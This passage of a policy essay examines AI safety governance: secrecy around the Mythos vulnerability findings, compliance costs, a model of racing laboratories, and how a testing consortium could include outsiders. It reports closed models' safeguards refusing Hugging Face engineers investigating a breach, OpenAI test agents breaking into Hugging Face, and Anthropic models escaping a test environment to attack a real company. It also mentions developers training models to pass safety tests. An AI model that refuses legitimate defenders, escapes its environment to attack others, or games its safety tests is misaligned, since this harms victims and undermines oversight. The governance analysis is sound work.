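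The delay helped the users of some software considerably, but perhaps did not help the users of much other software at all. Flaws that reached their maintainers in April had a fair chance of being gone from most computers by the end of the year, unlike those still in Anthropic's queue in November. Only 5,087 of the 37,966 findings had reached a maintainer by November, though an unknown number of the others are duplicates or mistakes.

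We can't yet tell from attack records how much the secrecy around Mythos helped. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack. That could mean that secrecy kept criminals from getting Mythos, or that they managed well enough without it.

### The victim whose questions the models refused

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's engineers had to find out quickly what the agents had done. According to the Swiss news site bluewin, they first tried closed American models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the queries. The engineers then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China.

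An investigator might paste some of an intruder's code into a model and ask which weakness the code exploits. A thief who had bought the code could ask the same question. A model that refuses everyone who asks will stop some thieves, but it will also leave some victims without its help.

This is the clearest case of a restriction harming an outsider, and it happened during an emergency the outsider had done nothing to cause. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show how much time the outsider lost to the refusals or how much more damage the agents did in the meantime. A shared regime also didn't cause the refusals, since each developer had its own safeguards. If the developers had agreed on common safeguards, a victim turned away by one would have had even less reason to try the next.

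By May, Anthropic had begun a program that lifts some safeguards for security professionals it has verified. This is a sensible remedy for firms that apply in advance, but it does little for a firm that learns it needs help only after intruders are inside its network. A regime would therefore also need someone who can verify a victim within an hour or so.

Hugging Face got its answer only because a developer in another country had published a model that nobody could switch off. A regime that kept such models off the internet would have left it without either kind of model. But a thief can download GLM 5.2 just as easily, without anyone's permission. This one successful defense shows that restricting open-weight models hurts some defenders, but it doesn't show that outsiders as a whole are safer when those models are available.

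A few days later, Nvidia and nearly 40 other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, which plans an openly available security toolkit. Nvidia argues that blanket limits on open models would weaken everyone's defenses. As bluewin points out, Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it profits when there are more models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which stayed out, profit from keeping their models closed.

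### Compliance costs and who has to pay them

A fixed compliance cost burdens small firms most, but lawmakers can exempt them, and the main statutes on frontier models do so to different degrees.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

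The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act sets no minimum revenue for these duties.

Suppose a developer can rent chips for $2 an hour each, and each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. The developer would pay about $140 million to reach California's computing threshold and $14 million to reach Europe's. A laboratory with a total budget of $10 million could not reach either. A young company with no revenue and $50 million from investors could easily come under the European duties but not the Californian ones. So the complaint about small firms is weak against SB 53 but has some force against the EU AI Act, mainly for companies that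 have few staff or low sales but spend heavily on computing.

Official estimates of the cost mostly concern products other than frontier models. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that an average "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes software for screening job applicants, would be priced at about €170,000. Compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, which together is between 5 and 9 percent of the price. But this was a forecast made before the Act was final, and checking recruitment software has little in common with testing a frontier model for nerve-agent risks.

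The legal thresholds also don't protect anyone from a private regime. The small laboratory in the earlier example spends $1 million on tests because its customers ask for the results, and a hospital can still require them from a supplier that the legislature exempted. Members who wanted to spare small firms would have to write their own exemption and persuade customers to accept it. They should base it on what a model can do, because even a ten-person laboratory can have a dangerous model.

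### A model of three racing laboratories

Slowing down also affects outsiders, but no regime has yet slowed development enough for anyone to measure the effect. Gan (2026) studies the question with an economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three identical laboratories start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race toward one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

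A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the value of all of them. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes the later, more dangerous steps less risky, so a slower race is safer in the baseline. But a laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win a large commercial prize. With a year's lead, its odds against a given rival are 2.5 times as good.

Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. For a racing laboratory, the required reduction is

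*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories (3), *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for the money (0.25 percent), *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). The first term is 0.75 percent, three times *r*, because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term, the incentive to win the prize, is 7.5 percent. A racing laboratory would therefore accept a month's delay only if it reduced the danger by about 8.3 percent, whereas three laboratories under a common rule would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 percent.

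In the model's baseline, three racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three as a group, they put 0.06 percent of their computing power into that research and take 69 months to finish, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. If only one laboratory slows to that rate, the chance is still 57 percent. The White House accord doesn't slow the race in this model because it lets each company choose its own speed.

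The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the racers would spend half of their computing power on research. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. The model is more useful for explaining why one company's restraint achieves so little than for estimating actual risk.

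Its more surprising result is that open source would slow laboratories to the same pace as the common rule, without their having to agree on one. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. Gan notes that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that publication would also help foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Publishing research findings also differs from publishing a finished model's parameters, so a university can't use the result to judge whether its open-weight model makes the world safer.

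Gan's model contains no outsiders. The common rule maximizes the three laboratories' combined payoff, which excludes consumers' benefits and anyone else's losses from a catastrophe. Under the rule, a nurse in Nairobi would face a probability of catastrophe 69 percentage points lower, but she would wait 51 months longer for whatever the finished AI could do for her patients. If a catastrophe would harm her as much as going without those benefits for *X* months, then on a rough calculation she gains from the rule when 0.69 times *X* exceeds 51, or when *X* is more than about 74 months (just over six years).

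In the 25 percent case, Gan's formula for arrival dates implies a delay of about 30 months for a reduction of 21 points, so *X* would have to be about 12 years. If the catastrophe would kill her, she gains easily in both cases unless she is old or ill. Someone with a disease that the finished AI would soon cure might reasonably prefer the race.

In the model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Members could also cite these figures to argue for keeping newcomers out, but each new laboratory in the model has as much computing power as the others. A company with ten employees and a $10 million budget would have far less, so the figures are no reason to refuse it a copy of a safety test.

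### Data that would answer the question

The most useful figure would be the time from the discovery of a flaw to its repair, for similar software inside and outside a regime. The measurement should start when the model finds the flaw, because a delay of months is as dangerous in the members' queue as in a maintainer's. It should also include flaws that nobody has repaired yet, since leaving them out makes every program look faster than it is. Researchers would then need the time until hospitals and banks installed the patch, and the number of successful attacks before they did.

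Comparing partners with everyone else would still be misleading, because Anthropic chose partners whose software matters most. If more projects apply for scans than it can handle, it could pick at random among projects of similar importance and scan the rest six months later. That would cost the company almost nothing, and any difference in repair times between the two groups during those months would be hard to attribute to anything but the scans.

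*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes counting accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time rather than candidate flaws per dollar. If a team spent 90 hours on 45 reports that led to 30 accepted fixes, the rate would be one fix every three hours. Members could publish this figure alongside the number of flaws they find, if maintainers were willing to track their time. Members could also publish how often their models refuse verified defenders and how long a company under attack waits for an exception.

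Useful evidence about small laboratories would include the share of their budgets they spend on the members' tests, the number of sales they lose while waiting for results, and the number of new developers entering the market each year. A fall in new entrants after a regime began wouldn't prove that the regime caused it, because the price of computing power might also have risen. It would help to compare developers that buy the same chips but differ in whether their customers demand the members' tests. Any count of affected developers should include companies that gave up before releasing anything, which are the hardest to find and may have lost the most.

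## Can a testing consortium include outsiders and still do its work?

Fairness to outsiders is a reason to open a consortium up, but some of its material could endanger those same outsiders if more than a very few people had it. If the consortium published everything, the small laboratory could immediately download the nerve-agent test, run it and show its customers the result, which would spare it most of its losses. A poisoner could download the test too, though, and a thief could look up unrepaired software flaws.

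Tests also have to stay secret from the developers who take them. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to refuse exactly those and leave the rest of its dangerous chemistry knowledge intact. Members can cheat as easily as outsiders, and the largest stand to lose the most money if they fail. So it would be a mistake to let only the six largest developers read the questions. The material should go to the people who need it to run a test or repair a flaw, whoever employs them.

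### What to publish and what to lock away

| Material | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| The risks tested for, the pass mark, the scoring rules, the fees, and how many models failed | Everyone |
| Testing software, incident reports, and tricks for getting around safeguards that developers have since blocked | Vetted testers and security staff at any developer, member or not |
| Nerve-agent questions and their answers, unrepaired flaws, and unreleased models | The few people who run the test or write the repair |

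The Frontier Model Forum already publishes a lot of material that belongs in the first row, including early best practices for safety evaluations in July 2024 and a report on advanced cyber risks in February 2026.

The second row depends on vetting, which should apply to people rather than companies. A vetter would check who someone is, why they need the material and how they would store it. If a chemist at the small laboratory passes, she should get the testing software on the same day as a chemist at Google, while a Google salesman shouldn't get it at all.

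Launch dates don't belong in any of the rows. Testers need them to plan their work, but for antitrust reasons the members shouldn't see one another's.

### Who may join

A fair rule would admit every developer whose customers ask for the consortium's results. It would also give seats to some of those who bear the risks but don't build models, such as hospitals and volunteer software maintainers.

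The Frontier Model Forum is much narrower. Under the criteria in its *Membership* as of 2024, a firm had to show that it could develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It also needed public guidelines for managing their risks, safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release, and a commitment to help fund the forum for at least three years. The forum's *Our mission* counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a laboratory whose newest model only matches one of those can't join.

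The forum deliberately made this definition broader than the current state of the art. The definition is reasonable for a club that studies the newest dangers, but it would be unreasonable for a consortium whose certificate every hospital asks for, because a ten-person laboratory would need the certificate and have no say in how to earn it. The criteria don't exclude open-weight developers as such, since Meta joined in 2024, when it was publishing the weights of its Llama models.

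The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026, is far easier to join. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that it passed 120 member organizations in about a week, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still not among them. Thinking Machines, which is outside the White House accord, was a founding member. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI had just signed a separate statement supporting open-weight models, so hostility to those models doesn't fully explain why the two companies were absent. In September, the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia.

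As bluewin points out, the alliance's members take on no legally binding obligations, which may be one reason it has grown so quickly. It includes many of the firms that a testing regime would affect, but not three of the developers whose models most need testing. Those three belong to the forum, which includes few of the other affected firms.

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a consortium of developers and outside evaluators that would coordinate tests and produce standards. The paper listed only six known outside evaluators, though it did not claim the list was complete. Nobody built the consortium as proposed. Britain and the United States instead founded government institutes to test models, and in February 2024 the American institute assembled a consortium of more than 200 organizations,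 including the leading laboratories, to develop testing guidelines.

The newest plan is again for a private body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hoped to launch an authority without government oversight by early 2027, to set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. The Chinese report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the founders had not settled the membership rules. They expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments. That would save those developers some money, but if their models later reach the threshold, they will face standards that others have already written.

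Members may worry that a wide membership would let in careless firms, or fronts for criminals and hostile governments. This would be a serious worry if every member got the test questions about nerve agents. A dishonest member can do much less damage if joining brings only a vote, a place in the queue for tests and the right to nominate staff for vetting.

### Who pays

Suppose five members share a yearly budget of $40 million. All the figures in this example are invented.

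| Member's yearly revenue | Equal fee | Equal fee as share of revenue | Fee in proportion to revenue | Share of votes if votes follow the proportional fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $8 million | 0.01% | $23.4 million | 58.5% |
| $40 billion | $8 million | 0.02% | $15.6 million | 39% |
| $2 billion | $8 million | 0.4% | $780,000 | 2% |
| $500 million | $8 million | 1.6% | $195,000 | 0.5% |
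| $50 million | $8 million | 16% | $19,500 | 0.05% |

Equal votes go naturally with equal fees, but the smallest member would almost certainly leave rather than pay 16 percent of its revenue. If the two smallest left, the other three would have to pay $13.3 million each. If the $2 billion firm also left, the last two would pay $20 million each, which is $4.4 million more than the second-largest firm would pay under the proportional fee.

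The proportional fee makes it cheap for small firms to join, but it makes votes hard to allocate. If votes are proportional to fees, the largest member can decide everything alone. If each member has one vote, the three smallest, who together pay just under $1 million, can outvote the two who pay $39 million, and the large members might then refuse to fund anything ambitious.

Existing industry bodies allocate votes and participation differently. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists a $350,000 tier with a guaranteed board seat and full voting rights, and another tier priced by number of employees. The Coalition for Secure AI's *join us* offers each organization one vote on its governing board. Under OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023), the board guides the foundation, but anyone may take part in the technical work without joining.

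A testing consortium could charge members in proportion to their revenue and keep votes about money separate from decisions about tests. A budget would pass only if most members supported it and those supporters together paid more than half of it. The largest member in the example could then veto spending, which seems tolerable given how much it pays, but it would have no power over the pass mark.

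If fees are low, a company could set up 20 tiny firms and buy each of them a vote, much as the steel producers bought memberships in the fire association. To prevent this, the consortium could limit each corporate group to one vote and give votes only to developers that have had a model tested. It should also base a start-up's fee on its computing bill if the start-up has no revenue but spends heavily on training.

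### Who writes the tests

The Frontier Model Forum warns in its report on third-party assessments that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure ordinary microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. A model built for medical students might fail such a safety test because it knows microbiology well. The small laboratory that built it would probably notice the mistake sooner than a large competitor, and would have more reason to point it out.

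Outsiders should be able to criticize the tests, but each extra person who reads the real questions could leak them. The consortium could publish a harmless version with the same format and difficulty, about making a dye instead of a nerve agent. Anyone could then point out faults, such as rewarding textbook knowledge or penalizing an unusual design. A few vetted experts would check that the secret version had the same structure and that its writers had fixed those faults. Public review wouldn't catch mistakes specific to nerve agents, so some of the experts should come from outside the consortium.

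Keeping testers independent is harder than keeping their work secret. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, in either direction. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A consortium could go further by paying testers from the common budget and assigning them at random. The White House accord contains no similar provisions.

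The forum reports that few organizations can do this work, so a ban on testers who have ever worked for a developer would leave very few. A waiting period is more realistic. The consortium could also pay university chemists to learn how to test models, which would take time but add testers who don't depend on the industry for their next job.

### Who sees the results

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that used the companies' model outputs to train their own models. Sharing this information could serve safety, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the companies' sales. A small laboratory could reasonably hesitate to give its unreleased model to a body where its largest competitors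 discuss their rivals.

A developer would have less to fear if testers reported to it and not to the other members. The developer would see its full result, apart from the secret questions. Everyone else, including the other members, would see only whether the model passed, when it was tested and which version was tested. If the test revealed a danger that other developers' models might share, the testers would describe it to all those developers without naming the model.

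Brundage and colleagues make a similar division for audits, with redacted reports for the public and full ones for a company's board, its executives and sometimes its regulator. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an auditor relied on the company's word. Level 1 matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They recommend level 2, which requires more access to private information and less trust in the company's statements, for the companies nearest the state of the art. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception, but levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

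This would help an outsider, such as a hospital, choose between two suppliers. A hospital that saw only the word "passed" would treat a weekend's tests and a six-month investigation alike. The reports should also expire, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, because an update can change a model within days.

Publishing failures may help criminals choose which model to use. That risk is small if nobody outside the company has the model yet. If the model is already on sale, the consortium could give the developer 30 days to repair it before publishing. An open-weight model that people have already downloaded is the hardest case, because no repair reaches every copy. The consortium could ask the sites that host it to take it down, and then announce the failure without saying which kind of question exposed it.

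### How an outsider can appeal

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. A firm that FINRA refuses to admit can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. An authority without government oversight would have to provide its own appeal process. If the small laboratory is refused membership, vetting or a test, it should get written reasons and an appeal decided by people who had no part in the refusal and don't compete with the laboratory.

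Sometimes a consortium has to keep its reasons for rejecting someone secret. It may have turned down the laboratory's chemist because an intelligence service suspects her brother of selling chemicals. In some national security cases, British courts use special advocates, lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns, but usually can't discuss the case with that person afterward. A consortium could use them too. This is a poor substitute for a normal hearing, because the chemist may be the only one who can spot an error in the evidence, such as that she has no brother. The advocate should therefore at least be able to tell her what kind of concern it is.

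A developer that disputes a failed test will usually ask for another one. Suppose the test wrongly fails 5 percent of safe models and wrongly passes 10 percent of dangerous ones. If a model needs to pass only one of two independent attempts, the share of safe models that fail drops to 0.25 percent, but the share of dangerous models that pass rises to 19 percent. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, which is safer than an automatic second attempt. If the testers find an error, they can cancel the first result and start again with new questions. Otherwise, they should count any second attempt together with the first.

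### How to warn people outside

On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, one attack spread to a real cybersecurity company's infrastructure. Anyone who runs risky tests should know in advance whom to call if a model escapes the test environment, and should call them before finishing the internal investigation.

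Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have drafted a plan for such warnings, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an exchange that would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses from organizations, notify those affected and look for safeguards that keep failing. No single vendor or part of the industry would control its findings, and the same process would apply to open and closed systems. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists the proposed members, who include customers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure as well as developers.

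The draft compares SAFE with NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Pilots are more willing to report a near miss to NASA than to the agency that can suspend their licenses. Developers may also say more if nobody can use their reports against them. But a company whose systems have been broken into needs to know who did it, both to repair them and to claim compensation. SAFE could reasonably hide a developer's name from other members, but not from the victim.

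The exchange would also need to know whom a danger affects. It could ask every hospital which programs it runs, but thieves would want that list. It could more safely announce that a program needs an update, or that users should switch off a feature until one is ready, and let each hospital check whether it runs that program. Hospitals could receive these announcements without joining or paying.

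### When closed material is released

Closed material needs different expiry dates. A flaw no longer needs to be secret once most users have installed the patch, but a recipe for a nerve agent stays dangerous. The consortium might publish the details of a flaw 90 days after a patch is available, and publish the harmless questions in a test when it replaces them. It would keep the nerve-agent questions closed, but an outsider would check every year that nothing was being kept with them merely because it embarrassed a member.

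Members may object that a fixed disclosure date helps attackers when a repair is slow. The consortium could let them ask for more time if they give a reason and a new date. Without dates, secrecy tends to continue because nobody gets around to ending it.

The consortium can give outsiders some protection even while a test is secret. It can add random text to the file of questions and run the file through a program that produces a short string of characters called a hash. Nobody can work out the questions from the hash, but changing even a comma in the file produces a different hash. If the consortium publishes the hash before testing begins, a vetted reviewer can later use it to confirm that the small laboratory and Google faced the same questions, though not that the questions were good.

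### Testing open-weight models fairly

Many safety tests really measure how much control a developer keeps over its model:

- **Monitoring:** Does the developer notice when a user asks about nerve agents, and close the account?
- **Filters:** Does a separate program block dangerous questions and answers?
- **Refusals:** Does the model decline, and keep declining when users press it?
- **Withdrawal:** How quickly can the developer repair the model or switch it off?

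The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or withdraw the copies its users run, even if the model can't help with chemistry. Users can delete the filters on their copies and can often retrain the model until it stops refusing. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* concedes that these risks are real but argues that keeping weights closed doesn't stop determined attackers either. Even the Paris call assumes that developers keep some control over their systems. BetaKit reports that the call's corporate signatories agreed to shut their systems down when things go wrong, but Mistral, one of the signatories, can't do that for copies on its users' machines.

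A test of added risk would ask how much more harm someone could do with the model than with what they can already get. It might work like this:

1. Testers spend a fixed sum, perhaps $20,000, trying to remove the model's safeguards.
2. Volunteers with some laboratory training attempt a harmless task that takes the same skills as making a nerve agent. By lot, half of them get the internet and the models that anyone can already download, and half also get the new model.
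3. Graders who don't know which group a volunteer was in decide who succeeded.
4. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the added risk.

Testers would spend as much trying to get around a closed model's safeguards as a customer could. Open and closed models would need the same pass mark. A closed model's developer would get credit for monitoring only to the extent that it stopped misuse.

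Such trials are expensive. In an invented trial with 100 volunteers in each group, 10 succeed without the new model and 11 with it. The estimated added risk is one percentage point, but the 95 percent margin of error is about 8.5 points either way, so the true figure could be above 9. To rule out an added risk above 5 points at the same success rates, the testers would need about 450 volunteers per group. At $2,000 per volunteer, the trial would cost $1.8 million, more than the small laboratory could pay. That is 4.5 percent of the $40 million budget in the fee example, so a consortium could afford a few such trials a year. It could use cheap written tests first and save the trials for models that do alarmingly well on them.

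Comparing each new model with what people can already get allows small increases in risk to add up. If each model may add one point to the existing risk, ten releases can add ten points even though every one passed. The consortium could prevent this by comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date. But then it might reject a model when an equally dangerous one is already free to download, which would hurt the developer and protect hardly anyone. A fixed date seems the better rule, with an exception for a developer that can show its model adds nothing to what is already available.

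People may find better ways to use a model two years after its release, and only a closed developer can respond to that. Open-weight developers should therefore also accept a somewhat wider safety margin, but no wider than this difference justifies.

In other respects open-weight models are easier to test. The testers can run the model on their own machines, so its developer never sees the questions, and the forum notes that open models may help assessors repeat one another's work. A model that fails the tests might still be useful to some outsiders. The university that keeps patient records on site could perhaps get the weights under a contract, subject to the same storage checks as other dangerous material.

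A test of added risk doesn't measure a model's benefits, which also matter. According to NVIDIA, Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 actions when it investigated July's attack. Whoever decides on a release should weigh such benefits separately, because if testers lowered a model's risk score for being useful, readers couldn't tell from the score how dangerous the model was.

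### Why every American nuclear operator joined

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it.

The operators had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also made every reactor's owner contribute if an accident cost more than the operator's own insurance covered. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. Their shared insurer required membership in the institute and considered its grades when setting premiums. The government licensed every plant and could close it, so no operator could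 run a plant without the government knowing.

The utilities also had little to lose by helping one another. Most were local monopolies that could pass their costs on to customers. A utility in Ohio lost no sales by explaining to one in Georgia how to maintain a pump.

AI developers share little except the fear of a disaster that would discredit them all. They compete for the same customers, need no license to train a model, and don't automatically pay for one another's accidents. A small developer can also start up quickly in a country that no consortium has contacted. So an invitation to join will probably not be enough, however fair the fees are.

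The nuclear institute is a less encouraging example for people who live near the plants, because it kept its inspection reports confidential. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a public interest group, spent years trying to obtain safety reports that the institute had given to the government, and lost in a federal appeals court in 1992. Confidentiality may have made operators more candid with one another, but a family living beside a badly run plant couldn't find out how the institute had graded it. An AI consortium could admit every developer and still withhold its findings from the people who use their systems.

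Insurers and large buyers could supply some of the pressure that the AI industry lacks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defense, and to settle what insurance must cover. If a hospital's insurer accepted only tested models, most developers that wanted to sell to the hospital would join the consortium. Because they would have little choice, the consortium would owe small laboratories a test on the same day and on the same terms as everyone else.
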